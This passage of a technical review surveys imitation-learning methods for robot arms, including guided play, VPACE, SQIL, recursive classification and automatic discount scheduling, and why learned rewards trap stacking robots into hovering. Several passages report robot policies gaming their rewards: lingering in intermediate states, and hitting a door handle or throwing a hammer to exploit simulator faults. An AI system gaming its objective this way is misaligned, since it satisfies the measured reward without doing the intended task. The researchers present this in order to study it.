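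DAC did sometimes learn to grasp in the 2021 experiments. It failed completely on Stack, but on Unstack-Stack its policies learned to take the blue block off the green one and put it back over and over instead of leaving it stacked. Ablett and colleagues noticed this because DAC scored far worse by the handwritten reward than by its success rate, which counted any stack that lasted half a second.

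### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of LfGP matter, Ablett and colleagues varied them one at a time on Stack:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Half the demonstrations | Still expert-level, but slower |
| Only every 20th step of the demonstrations | Still expert-level, but slower |
| Ordinary pairs in place of the extra final states | Still better than DAC and BC |
| No expert transitions in policy and Q-function updates, and no bias towards final states | Still expert-level, but slower |
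| Random scheduler without handwritten sequences | Little difference |
| Learned scheduler | Slightly slower |
| No scheduler, with the Stack policy always in control | Clearly worse |

The order of the tasks seems to matter little. With purely random scheduling, the exact sequence Reach, Lift, Stack, Open-Gripper would come up only about once in 400 episodes, or roughly 14 times during training, while Lift followed directly by Stack would come up about once in three episodes. Frequent short combinations may have been enough because the shared buffer lets the Stack policy join them.

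The learned scheduler did poorly in LfGP, although learning the schedule helped in SAC-X. One reason may be that the SAC-X scheduler maximises a true reward for finished stacks, while the LfGP scheduler maximises the main task's learned reward. If that reward is high for hovering, the learned scheduler may favour sequences that end in a hover, which a random scheduler would not. However, the difference between the learned and random schedulers was small, and Ablett and colleagues did not examine which sequences the learned one chose most often.

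The variant without a scheduler is the most informative about the cause of failure. It keeps the auxiliary demonstrations, the auxiliary discriminators and the shared network layers, and it still trains policies for reaching and lifting, but those policies never move the arm. In the 2021 version, Ablett and colleagues had expected the shared layers to speed up learning of the main task. The variant still did worse than full LfGP in both versions, so the agent evidently needed to attempt grasps as well as learn about them from demonstrations.

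This supports the view that DAC lacked useful experience, but it doesn't show why the practice helps. The Stack policy and Q-function may learn from it, or it may give the Stack discriminator better negative examples. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by withholding the auxiliary policies' transitions from the Stack discriminator in one run and from the Stack policy and Q-function in another.

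Learning without a scheduler is possible. When Riedmiller and colleagues let only the stacking policy control their simulated arms, the policy succeeded occasionally in the first half of training and learned the task late. They suggest that the shared layers made touching and lifting the block more likely. Their 36 arms also gave the policy far more practice than a single arm would.

### An auxiliary task that taught the wrong habit

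Auxiliary rewards can also be wrong. In the first demonstrations of Open-Gripper, the expert started from a fresh episode with an open, empty gripper and immediately commanded it to open while hovering near the blocks, so the data contained no example of releasing a block.

This caused a problem when the scheduler switched to Open-Gripper while the robot held the blue block above the green one. Opening the gripper there should have completed the stack, but the robot first moved the block away from the green one and then dropped it on the tray. Ablett and colleagues explain that this matched the demonstrations better, since the gripper never held one block over another in them.

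The Open-Gripper reward was therefore misspecified, and more practice would probably have made the habit more reliable. The demonstrations were correct examples of opening a gripper, but they started from different states than the learner would face.

To correct this, Ablett and colleagues had the expert perform another task for 45 steps before switching to Open-Gripper, so that some demonstrations included a release. For Close-Gripper, the expert first spent 15 steps on Lift, so that the fingers often closed around a block. They also tried handwritten rewards and policies for the two gripper tasks, but both made LfGP considerably worse.

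The new Open-Gripper data were harder to reuse because half of them now depended on the main task. Counting that half separately raises the total for the four main tasks from 9,000 pairs to about 10,500, which is still less than half of what single-task BC used.

In principle, every auxiliary task has the same problem, because its policy takes over wherever the previous one stopped. The 2021 version tested a more general solution, *play-based* data, in which the expert switches between randomly chosen tasks without resetting the scene. With this data, LfGP generally learned faster on Stack, Unstack-Stack and Bring, but its final performance did not change significantly on those tasks and fell on Insert. Ablett and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because ordinary demonstrations contain more examples of the last movement from a near-insertion to a complete one. Play-based data are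 also specific to a set of tasks, so a new main task requires collecting new data.

### What the practice costs

The method requires someone to choose the auxiliary tasks and provide demonstrations in separate, labelled segments. Ablett and colleagues consider both requirements reasonable in many cases but acknowledge that suitable tasks may be hard to find. They used six or seven tasks at a time and do not know how many the method could handle. A later version by the same group is less demanding because it uses examples of finished tasks instead of demonstrations.

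LfGP also needs as much practice as DAC, at least two million steps per task. According to the notes that Ablett and colleagues published with their code, the first two million steps took about 32 hours on one GPU, more than twice as long as DAC took. Starting from policies trained with multitask BC lowered the final performance.

Switching tasks on real hardware adds another risk, because the arm may be moving quickly under one policy when another takes over and commands something quite different. Ablett and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's movements and suggest blending one policy into the next, but they tested LfGP only in simulation. The closest evidence from a physical robot is Riedmiller and colleagues' lifting experiment, which used handwritten rewards.

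Some of the work can be shared across several main tasks. In the 2021 version, Ablett and colleagues took a trained model and its replay buffer, added outputs for a new main task and continued training. They transferred a Move-Object model to Stack and Bring, a Stack model to Unstack-Stack, and a Bring model to Insert. Success rates rose faster than with training from scratch on every task except Unstack-Stack, and the gain was clearest on Bring. Unstack-Stack took about as long to learn and ended with a considerably lower success rate, which they could not explain. Training was faster on all four tasks when measured by the handwritten reward.

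These comparisons count only practice on the new task. They show that transfer reduces the practice needed by a laboratory that already has a suitable model, but training a model specially for the transfer could require as much practice as the transfer saves.

### Subtasks with human help

In *SC-AIRL* (2024), Xiang and colleagues similarly found that standard AIRL stops exploring too early on long tasks and fails to learn the whole task because it never fully matches the expert's distribution. Like LfGP, their method divides the task into subtasks with demonstrations for each, but its subtasks share one reward function and one estimate of future reward.

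In SC-AIRL, a person also intervenes during training to keep exploration from ending prematurely. Xiang and colleagues report that SC-AIRL significantly outperformed their baselines on robot manipulation tasks. This is weaker evidence that subtasks alone help, because a person who guides the robot past a difficult grasp can supply the missing transitions directly. Human intervention may still be practical on a real robot if a few minutes of help replace many hours of failed attempts.

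### Finding the tasks automatically

Several groups have tried to automate the choices that Ablett and colleagues made by hand. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early approach, a 2020 extension of SAC-X that derived auxiliary tasks from the robot's raw sensor data for tasks such as catching a ball in a cup. These auxiliary tasks require little knowledge of the main task, but they aren't guaranteed to lead to a grasp.

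More recent systems divide demonstrations into steps. In *InSight* (2026), a vision-language model first turns the task instruction into an ordered list of simple movements. It then assigns each video frame to one of them, checking the image against a description of the gripper's motion, and returns the boundaries between movements. It can also propose a movement missing from the demonstrations, but only along or around a single axis. This kind of segmentation could replace much of the manual labelling for LfGP.

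*GORDON* (2026) finds the boundaries without a list of named steps. It trains a reward model on the whole task, divides the demonstrations according to how the learned reward changes over time, and trains a separate reward model and policy for each segment. The paper reports strong success rates on seven manipulation tasks, four of which involve several steps in order. A deceptive reward could put the segment boundaries in unhelpful places, for example if the first model gave a high reward for hovering with or without the block.

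Other work automates scheduling. *Game On* (2024) uses a language model to plan block towers as sequences of skills from a library of 18, including reaching, lifting and stacking, but the skills still have engineered rewards. *AtomicRL* (2026) estimates which subtasks the robot has not yet mastered and concentrates sampling and exploration on them. A robot that can reach but not grasp would therefore practice grasping more. LfGP's random scheduler, by contrast, gives each auxiliary task the same share of practice however well the robot performs it.

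Language models can also write rewards. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), a model writes the code for an auxiliary reward that becomes one weighted component of the robot's training signal. Unlike an auxiliary task with its own policy, this reward directly changes what the main policy is trained to maximise. If the generated code rewarded keeping the gripper near the green block, for example, it could reinforce hovering. In LfGP, a badly chosen auxiliary task can waste practice or, as with Open-Gripper, undo progress, but the Stack policy is still trained to maximise only the Stack reward.

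## Examples of finished tasks in place of full demonstrations

Guided play still needs demonstrations of every task, and its main reward still comes from a discriminator that may overrate hovering. The same laboratory later tried to do without both the demonstrations and the discriminator. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) train a robot from single states in which a task is already complete. Their method, VPACE, learned stacking and insertion in simulation and two tasks on a real arm. Their experiments also suggest that a robot can get stuck even with a sound reward if its Q-values are wrong.

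### Rewarding only the result

In most states of a stacking demonstration, nothing is stacked yet. A method that matches the whole trajectory still rewards the robot for resembling these states. Ablett and colleagues object that intermediate states then receive the same positive reward as final ones, even though they may not lead to the best final state.

Suppose a robot receives +0.1 for each step it spends in a state that the expert visits and −0.1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Waiting beside the blue block forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, as much as completing the stack and staying there. If only finished stacks earn +0.1, waiting is worth −10. In adversarial imitation, the reward for waiting should fall as the robot waits more, but this can be slow.

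Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, call learning from finished states alone *example-based control*. The robot receives a set of success examples, with no rewards and no trajectories. It has to maximise the discounted probability of being in a successful state later on:

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ P(the task is complete after t steps).

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the probability that the current state counts as a success, but the robot is not given this probability.

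Success examples are often easier to collect than demonstrations. A person can place one block on another by hand and record the scene, even if nobody knows how to make the robot do it. But the examples do not determine how good each state is. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts objects on a shelf at eye level and a robot that more often uses the lowest shelf. An algorithm that compares the two sets of data may rate the higher shelf as better, even though the person used it only because it was more convenient.

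Rewarding only the result removes the incentive to linger halfway through a task, but it does not directly solve the hovering problem. Hovering over the green block with an empty gripper still resembles the *end* of a stacking demonstration. Ablett and colleagues acknowledge that a discriminator trained on success examples can still produce a deceptive reward, and they consider the problem worse than with full demonstrations.

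### Fixed labels in place of a discriminator

VPACE therefore takes its reward from soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which has no discriminator. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every learner transition a reward of 0. Half of each training batch comes from the expert and half from the learner, so the Q-function trains on positive rewards before the robot has ever succeeded.

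Reddy and colleagues designed SQIL for full demonstrations and tested it on games and simulated locomotion, where it outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL. Example-based control replaces the expert transitions with success examples. These have no action or next state, so VPACE takes the action from the current policy and uses the finished state as its own next state.

Although the labels are fixed, the average reward for a state still depends on how often each side visits it. If a state makes up a share p of the examples and a share q of the learner's data, its average label is

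p / (p + q),

which is the output of an ideal discriminator. VPACE uses −1 in place of 0 for the learner's data because this worked better, and the average becomes (p − q) / (p + q). Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, derive the same expression as the optimal reward for a related imitation method and point out that it is bounded. Here it always lies between −1 and 1, whereas DAC's log D − log(1 − D) has no limit in either direction.

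These averages also show how fixed labels could fail. If the learner spent all its time in finished states, their average label would fall to 0, still above the −1 that every unfinished state receives. This is useful when the states really are finished. But if the Q-function could not distinguish an empty hover from a finished stack, even constant hovering would have an average label of 0 while everything else received −1, so hovering would never become the worse option.

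The fixed labels guarantee that recorded successes and the robot's own hovers enter training with different rewards, but the Q-function still has to represent that difference. The difference may be easier for the Q-function to represent than for DAC's discriminator, because VPACE puts no gradient penalty on the Q-function to keep its output smooth. This advantage is plausible, but Ablett and colleagues do not report a test that moves the blue block while the gripper hovers.

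### The disagreement over recursive classification

Recursive classification of examples (RCE), which Eysenbach and colleagues proposed, also avoids a separate reward model. It trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the robot will complete the task at some *future* step. The ratio w = C / (1 − C) estimates the discounted probability of success, so the classifier serves as a Q-function.

For a success example, the classifier's target is 1. For one of the robot's own transitions, the target is

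γw′ / (1 + γw′),

where w′ is the estimate at the next step. If w′ is 0.60 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.594 / 1.594, or 0.37, which corresponds to a success estimate of 0.594 one step earlier. In this way, the estimate spreads backwards from finished states to the movements that lead there.

Eysenbach and colleagues trained RCE with 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. It outperformed SQIL, DAC and several other methods on all of them. None of the other methods made any progress on hammering a nail or moving an object between bins.

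Ablett and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with SQIL almost always doing better than RCE. They traced the conflict to the earlier version of SQIL, which used a classification loss instead of SQIL's usual squared error. It also lacked *n-step returns*, which base each update on several future steps instead of one, while RCE had used ten-step returns. When Ablett and colleagues reran the original code and added n-step returns to SQIL, the two methods performed almost identically. SQIL with a squared error did better than both on average. RCE's original lead therefore seems to come more from implementation than from its way of predicting success.

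### Auxiliary tasks defined by examples

Feedback from finished states is sparse. Ablett and colleagues point out that a picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long sequence of actions needed to load one. With SQIL's labels, gripping the blue block earns −1, the same reward as waving the gripper in the air. The Q-function can still learn that gripping is better, but only after the robot's experience connects a grasp to a finished stack.

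VPACE brings back auxiliary tasks to supply that experience. For the simulated block tasks, these are reach, grasp, lift and release, each defined by its own success examples. A grasp example shows the gripper closed around the block. As in guided play, a scheduler switches between the tasks' policies, and all the policies learn from the same stored transitions.

Unlike guided play, VPACE gives every task separate networks, because sharing layers substantially hurt performance.

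Defining tasks by examples also reduces the work of collecting data. For the real arm, Ablett and colleagues moved the robot by hand to a few successful positions for each task. They gathered all the examples in under a minute, though they still had to choose the auxiliary tasks.

### Values higher than success

Adding the auxiliary tasks created a new problem on the block tasks, where ACE, Ablett and colleagues' version without a value penalty, got significantly worse as training continued. The cause appeared to be Q-values too high to be correct for any state.

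An overestimate spreads to earlier steps because the target for each Q-value includes the estimate for the next state. The policy then shifts toward the overvalued actions. Normally, trying those actions would yield little reward and correct the estimate. But when several policies fill the replay buffer, each Q-function must estimate values for many states that its own policy seldom reaches, so the robot has fewer chances to test those estimates. This lack of testing probably explains the link that Ablett and colleagues propose between varied data and overestimation.

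They checked the values directly on Unstack-Stack and Insert. After 300,000 training steps, they ran each agent for one episode and subtracted the average value of the success examples from the Q-value at every step. The result should never exceed zero, because no state can be worth more than one in which the task is complete, but with ACE it clearly did.

The states with inflated values were strange, such as gripping both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block. The robot went to these states and did not complete the task. To an observer, this would look much like the hovering robot, even though every one of these states was labeled −1.

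### Deriving the value penalty

VPACE limits Q-values to the range that the rewards allow. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the discounted sum of all future rewards lies between two geometric series:

r_min / (1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ r_max / (1 − γ).

VPACE multiplies its labels by 0.1, so rewards run from −0.1 to 0.1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted return must lie between −10 and 10. Al-Hafez and colleagues use the bounds that fixed rewards place on the return to clip the targets in their Q-function updates.

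The upper limit of 10 is too loose early in training, when the Q-function may still value a finished stack at only 4. VPACE replaces it with the current average value of the success examples, V*. The lower limit stays at −10. The penalty, which applies to the learner's own data, is

λ · average of [max(Q − V*, 0)² + max(−10 − Q, 0)²].

It is zero for any value within the limits and grows with the square of the excess. The main experiments set λ to 10.

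Suppose V* is 4 and the Q-function gives a value of 7 to gripping both blocks at once. The step leading to that grip has a target of −0.1 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.83, while a finished stack has a target of 0.1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.06. The next update would therefore favor approaching a useless grip over finishing the stack. A limit of 10 would not prevent this. The VPACE penalty is 10 × (7 − 4)² = 90, which pushes the value of the grip down. Once that value reaches 4, the target for the step before the grip is −0.1 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.86, below the target for a finished stack.

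| Q-value of a learner's state, with V* = 4 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 7 | 90 |
| 3.5 | 0 |
| −11 | 10 |

As long as the next state's value is no more than V*, an unfinished state's target is at least 0.2 below a finished state's, the difference between their immediate rewards. The penalty strictly enforces this limit on value only if λ is infinite. In practice, the penalised agents stayed within the limit, and changing λ to 1 or 100 made no difference to performance.

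Ablett and colleagues also tried restraining Q-values by replacing the VPACE penalty with either a penalty on the size of all Q-values or Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. ACE had no success with either. The researchers suspect that the first penalizes legitimate values too heavily and that the second does not limit how large values can become.

### The exploding values in guided play

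Inflated values had already been a problem in the earlier experiments. In the appendix on guided play, Ablett and colleagues list the remedies they tried before settling on slower target updates and a penalty on large network weights. They lowered the discount factor to 0.95 and 0.9, clipped the losses, scaled the rewards down to a tenth, strengthened the discriminator's gradient penalty, trained the discriminator more often, and added the loss from Conservative Q-Learning. All of these harmed final performance.

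Some of the failures make sense given how widely the values can range. A discriminator output of 0.999 for an expert's action gives a reward of 6.9 under DAC's formula, which is worth 691 if repeated forever at a discount factor of 0.99. The same calculation gives −691 for an output of 0.001. Because the range is so wide and keeps shifting, no fixed limit separates a legitimate value from an error. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 narrows the range tenfold, but a reward 50 steps away (2.5 seconds in those experiments) then counts for only 0.5% as much as an immediate one. The stack that follows a grasp would therefore add very little to the grasp's value.

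### Value error or deceptive reward?

The high Q-values above the green block, which Ablett and colleagues took as evidence of a deceptive reward in DAC, could in principle have been errors of the same kind. Several variants of VPACE help to weigh the two explanations:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary tasks without the value penalty (ACE) | Got worse during training on the block tasks, but matched VPACE on the other simulated tasks |
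| SQIL with the value penalty but no auxiliary tasks | As good as plain SQIL or better, but far behind VPACE on the hardest tasks, including Stack and Insert |
| VPACE with DAC's discriminators in place of fixed labels | Slower, but eventually about as good as VPACE |

ACE's decline shows that bad values can ruin a policy even when the reward has no discriminator. But limiting the values with a penalty was not enough, because SQIL with the penalty still did far worse on stacking without the practice that auxiliary tasks provided. This does not settle what happened to DAC, which had thousands of expert transitions, while SQIL had only finished states.

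The variant with discriminators eventually learned, even though its rewards were the kind that can become deceptive. A robot trained with a discriminator can therefore avoid hovering if it practises the right skills and its values stay within limits.

Two further results suggest that value error is not the main cause. In guided play, adding expert transitions made the exploding values worse, but DAC also failed on Stack without those transitions. ACE severely overestimated its values on many of the simulated hand tasks but still performed reasonably in some cases. On balance, missing experience seems to be the larger cause of DAC's failure on stacking, though value error may have contributed.

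An experimenter could check more directly whether the reward or the Q-value estimate is at fault by letting the robot hover, recording the learned reward at each step and comparing the discounted sum with the Q-value. If hovering earned 0.02 per step, its true value over a long period would be about 2. A Q-value near 2 would suggest that the reward is at fault, while a Q-value of 10 would suggest that the estimate is too high. Adding the value penalty to plain DAC would also help test this.

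### Results in simulation

Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with 200 success examples for each main or auxiliary task and five random seeds per method. The tasks included the block tasks, several with a Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer and closing a box, and others with a five-fingered hand. The researchers measured success rates only on the block tasks. On the rest, they compared returns calculated from hand-written rewards that no method received in training.

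VPACE consistently solved all the block tasks. The results of DAC, RCE and SQIL, each trained only on success examples of the main task, varied much more between seeds. SQIL was the strongest of these three. VPACE's advantage was largest on the hardest tasks, such as Unstack-Stack and Insert.

The fourth competitor was SQIL with a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for unfamiliar states. The bonus came from random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error, which is larger in states the robot has rarely seen, becomes the bonus. This did not improve on plain SQIL, although it is a natural remedy for a robot that explores too little and it needs no auxiliary tasks. Ablett and colleagues speculate that the robot pursued the bonus at the expense of the task. A block can be in many new positions on a tray without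 being any closer to a stack, whereas a grasping task sends the robot to the states that stacking requires.

On the hand tasks, a policy could earn high returns without behaving sensibly. In the original versions, the robot's actions were absolute positions, which allowed very coarse movements. VPACE learned to open the door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and to drive in the nail by throwing the hammer. These movements exploited faults in the simulator and would probably have damaged real equipment, so the researchers added versions in which each action was a small change of position.

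These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for guided play, even on tasks with the same names, because Ablett and colleagues changed the setup. They reduced the control rate from 20 to 5 actions per second, which greatly improved performance. They also removed the force sensor, whose readings had errors at low forces. Finally, they improved how the state represents rotated blocks and dropped Move-Object from the auxiliary tasks.

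The slower control rate alone changes the learning problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 13% of an immediate one at 20 actions per second, but 61% at five actions per second. Each random action also lasts four times as long, so the robot moves further before it changes direction. Both effects make it easier to connect a grasp with a finished stack. Part of the progress since guided play may come from these changes, although every method in the newer comparison benefited from them.

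### A drawer and a door

Ablett and colleagues then trained a real Franka Emika Panda arm to open a drawer and a door. It received 50 success examples per task, with reach and grasp as auxiliary tasks. A camera tracked a printed marker on the drawer or door. VPACE learned to open the drawer consistently in about 100 minutes and the door in about 200, including time to reset the scene. SQIL alone did not learn to open either one.

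This is stronger evidence for practical use than the simulations of guided play, because the robot learned from scratch on real hardware. But the tasks were much simpler than stacking. Apart from opening and closing its fingers, the arm could move only along a line for the drawer and within a plane for the door, and it started about 20 to 25 cm from the handle. The handle was also attached to something that moves in only one way, whereas a block can slip, tip over or land in the wrong place.

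The researchers also made the arm more compliant and reset the scene whenever forces exceeded 20 newtons. A factory or home would need these precautions too, and even with them, hours of trial and error may be unacceptable around delicate objects.

### Examples, trajectories and sparse rewards

Ablett and colleagues tested whether demonstrations would help by giving the robot 200 states from expert trajectories in addition to the 200 success examples for each task. In another version, they also included the expert's actions. Both additions lowered the robot's best performance.

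Eysenbach and colleagues had found something similar without auxiliary tasks. Their method RCE, designed for success examples, failed when they trained it on random states from expert trajectories. SQIL also did worse with such states, even though it was designed for full demonstrations.

Ablett and colleagues attribute the measured drop in performance to reward hacking, in which the robot collects reward in intermediate states and neglects the final one. This explanation is still a hypothesis. To confirm it, they would need to show that the robot lingered in those states, for example by measuring how long it held the block without placing it.

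The value penalty is another possible explanation. It pushes down values above a limit, which is the average value of the expert data. If that average included intermediate states from the trajectories, it could fall below the value of a finished stack. For example, if finished stacks had a value of 8 and an equal number of intermediate states had a value of 4, the limit would be 6, and the penalty would push down the value of the robot's own successes. Computing the limit from the success examples alone would rule this out.

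A true sparse reward did even worse. When the researchers replaced the examples with a reward for completing each task, keeping the auxiliary tasks and a value penalty, the robot never completed Unstack-Stack or Insert. Riedmiller and colleagues had used sparse rewards to teach simulated arms to stack, but with far more practice. Success examples probably work better here because they make up half of every batch from the start, whereas a sparse reward contributes nothing until the robot first succeeds on its own.

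Halving the number of examples to 100 per task only slightly reduced performance on Insert. With 10, performance fell significantly, but on Unstack-Stack VPACE still far outperformed the other methods using their full sets of examples. Within each task, the finished states looked broadly alike. A task with several distinct good outcomes, such as putting a block in either of two slots, could need more examples, and Ablett and colleagues do not know whether VPACE would handle it well.

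## Rewarding steps in order, by stage or by success

Rewards based on success examples leave out the middle of a task. Another approach uses the whole demonstration but has the robot learn its steps in order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* after a simulated arm failed to put a basketball in a basket. The task comes from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

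An arm trained to imitate only the beginning of the demonstrations quickly learned to reach for the ball and grasp it. When the same method was used to train it on the whole demonstration, it never learned to grasp. Instead, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

This comparison is more direct evidence of a trap than the snapshots of the stacking robot. The arm and the learning method were the same in both cases, so grasping was not too hard to discover. During training on the whole demonstration, the arm lifted the ball in some exploratory episodes, but it usually soon dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket. These episodes earned more reward than sweeping in the first steps but much less later, so the arm learned a low value for lifting and rarely tried it again.

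Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to *progress dependency*: a robot has to master the earlier steps of a task before the later ones can succeed. Moving the gripper to the basket is useful only if the gripper is holding the ball. A hand-written reward usually accounts for this by being positive only while the robot holds the ball, but a reward for resembling the expert can be high at the basket even without the ball.

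### A trap without a discriminator

The basketball robot learned from video, without the expert's actions, and its reward came from comparing image features rather than from a classifier. A pretrained image network with fixed weights converted each observation, a stack of three consecutive camera frames, into a list of features. The cost c(oᵢ, oⱼᴱ) of pairing the robot's observation i with the expert's observation j is the cosine distance between their features, which is zero when the two lists are proportional.

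*Optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to pair up two whole trajectories. If each trajectory has T observations, a transport plan μ gives a weight μ(i, j) to every pair, and the weights for any one observation must add up to 1/T. The cheapest plan, μ*, determines the reward for step i:

rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(oᵢ, oⱼᴱ) · μ*(i, j).

A perfect match earns zero and anything else earns less. With several demonstrations, the method uses the one with the lowest total cost.

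Optimal transport should discourage constant hovering better than a discriminator that scores each step separately. It must match every expert observation to the robot's observations, so if the robot hovered at the basket for the whole episode, some of its observations would be matched to the expert's reaching and grasping, which would lower its reward. But the reward for a later match does not depend on the earlier ones, and the formula ignores the order of the observations, except for the brief movements visible within three frames.

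A simplified episode with four observations shows how sweeping can win. Suppose the cheapest plan pairs the robot's observations with the expert's in order. Sweeping the ball away costs 0.4 at the grasp and 0.1 at each of the next two steps, where the empty gripper follows the expert's path. Grasping the ball correctly and then dropping it costs nothing for two steps but 0.5 at each of the last two, because the gripper never gets to the basket. Dividing these costs by T = 4 gives the rewards:

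| Step | Sweeping the ball away | Grasping and dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the ball | 0 | 0 |
| Grasping | −0.100 | 0 |
| Carrying | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| Arriving at the basket | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | −0.148 | −0.244 |
| Return with γ = 0.45 | −0.052 | −0.037 |

With the usual discount factor of 0.99, sweeping has the higher return. Copying the whole demonstration would have a return of zero, which is higher than both, so this reward is deceptive but not misspecified.

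A smooth discriminator is the suspected cause of the trap in the stacking experiments. The basketball case shows that a fixed measure of visual similarity can also cause such a trap if the later scenes look much the same with and without the object.

### Raising the discount factor with progress

Discounting later rewards more heavily might help. With a discount factor of 0.45, as in the last row of the table, later rewards count for so little that grasping and dropping the ball earns a higher return than sweeping it away. A learner that compared only immediate rewards would also have avoided the shortcut in the six-state stacking example. But a robot that always discounted so heavily would gain little reward from preparing for later steps.

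Automatic Discount Scheduling (ADS), Liu and colleagues' method, therefore starts with a low discount factor and raises it as the robot masters more of the demonstration. To measure progress, ADS matches each of the robot's observations to the most similar expert observation and records where that expert observation falls in the demonstration. The recorded positions rise in order when the robot follows the expert closely and are jumbled when it does something else.

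The score is the length of the *longest increasing subsequence*, the longest strictly rising list that remains after deleting some of the numbers. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the score is 5, because deleting the second 2 and the 6 leaves 1, 2, 4, 5, 7.

ADS uses these scores to update k, the number of steps that the robot can already follow. It compares the first k + 1 steps of a recent episode with the same part of each demonstration. If the best score is at least 90% of the lowest score between any two demonstrations, k rises by one. The new discount factor is

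γ = 0.2^(1/k).

This formula makes γᵏ equal to 0.2, so a reward k or more steps ahead counts for at most a fifth of an immediate one. At k = 10, the discount factor is 0.85 and a reward 50 steps ahead counts for 0.03%. At k = 100, the discount factor is 0.98 and the same reward counts for 45%.

In the four-step example, sweeping has the higher return only when the discount factor is above 0.62. ADS would set the discount factor to 0.45 at k = 2, 0.58 at k = 3 and 0.67 at k = 4, so sweeping would have the higher return only once the robot could already follow the whole demonstration.

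ADS has a weakness in principle, because it measures progress with the same image features as the reward. If an empty gripper moving to the basket looked enough like a full one, k could keep rising without the robot ever grasping the ball. Judging by the training records, this does not appear to have been a serious problem in practice. The discount factor stopped rising for a while at the difficult stage of grasping and lifting the ball in the basketball task, and while the robot was learning to fit a ring over a peg in an assembly task.

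### Results on nine Meta-World tasks

Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine tasks, including hammering, opening a door and pushing a kettle with a stick. The robot received ten video demonstrations of each task, recorded from hand-coded controllers. They trained each method for two million frames with eight random seeds.

Optimal transport with ADS had the best final success rate on seven of the nine tasks. It also learned faster than the other methods on every task except locking a door, where every method did poorly. The gains were larger on tasks with strong progress dependency, such as basketball and pulling a lever. These final success rates don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract of a significant improvement on all nine tasks.

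ADS also did better than fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and generally better than two schedules that raised the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 at a preset pace. A lower discount factor harmed guided play, perhaps partly because Ablett and colleagues kept it low throughout training, whereas ADS raises it once the robot is ready for the later steps.

A low discount factor can help learning in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting, so these comparisons alone do not prove that the later rewards caused the trap. Liu and colleagues made that explanation more likely with a further experiment, in which they cut the demonstrations and episodes short at first and lengthened them during training. This also did better than plain optimal transport, although not as well as ADS. They explain that a robot gets no feedback beyond the cut, so learning stalls whenever the schedule underestimates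 the robot's progress.

They also tried rewarding the robot only for resembling the demonstration's final frame, but this did poorly on six tasks. The idea is similar to basing the reward on success examples, but here the robot had no auxiliary tasks to help it reach the final state.

The evidence is weaker for adversarial imitation. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues added ADS to GAIfO, a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives only observations. ADS significantly improved its results on five of the nine tasks. A discriminator that works from images can have other faults, such as relying on irrelevant features, that changing the discount factor would not correct. None of the tests used DAC or the block tasks, so it is unknown whether ADS would stop the stacking robot from hovering.

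One constant may also need tuning for each task. A value of 0.2 worked reasonably well throughout, but a smaller value was better for basketball, where the difficult step comes early, and a larger one was better for assembly, where it comes late. The value would be hard to choose without a true reward or a count of successes.

### Mixing imitation with a task reward

ADS changes how much each reward counts without checking whether the robot has picked anything up. Several other methods do check this, but they need information that the demonstrations do not contain.

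The most direct approach is to add a true task reward to the imitation reward, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) did in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*. Their simulated Jaco arm received

r = λ · r_imitation + (1 − λ) · r_task,

with λ set to 0.5. The imitation reward was GAIL's −log(1 − D), capped at 10. The task reward was a constant for each stage, so in stacking it changed only when the robot moved between reaching, lifting and stacking. Zhu and colleagues found this easier to write than a reward that changes continuously, and less likely to lead to poor solutions.

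The task reward can compensate for a misleading imitation reward only if it is large enough. Suppose D is 0.9 for an empty hover and 0.5 for a clumsy but successful grip on the block, so the imitation rewards are 2.30 and 0.69. For the grip to earn more in total, its stage reward must exceed the hover's by more than 1.61 per step at λ = 0.5, and by more than 3.76 at λ = 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues collected 30 human demonstrations for each of six tasks, including stacking, pouring and clearing a table. This took less than half an hour per task. The policy used only camera images and measurements from the arm, but training also relied on exact object positions from the simulator.

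The mixed reward solved all six tasks with occasional failures, which neither reward could do alone. On stacking, robots trained with only one of the two rewards learned to lift the block but not to stack it, while any λ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well. All three versions started many training episodes partway through a demonstration, so doing so was not enough without the mixed reward.

The robot also stopped at lifting when the discriminator received the full state of the arm. Zhu and colleagues normally gave the discriminator only the objects' positions and their distances from the gripper because, they explain, information about the arm leads it to focus on irrelevant aspects of the movement. The stacking robot's discriminator in the DAC experiments did receive measurements from the arm, so removing them could be a useful test.

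The imitation reward sometimes slowed the robot's learning. When the task was to clear two blocks from a table, the robot learned faster at first with the task reward alone. But it eventually did better with both rewards, using a strategy the human demonstrators had not shown.

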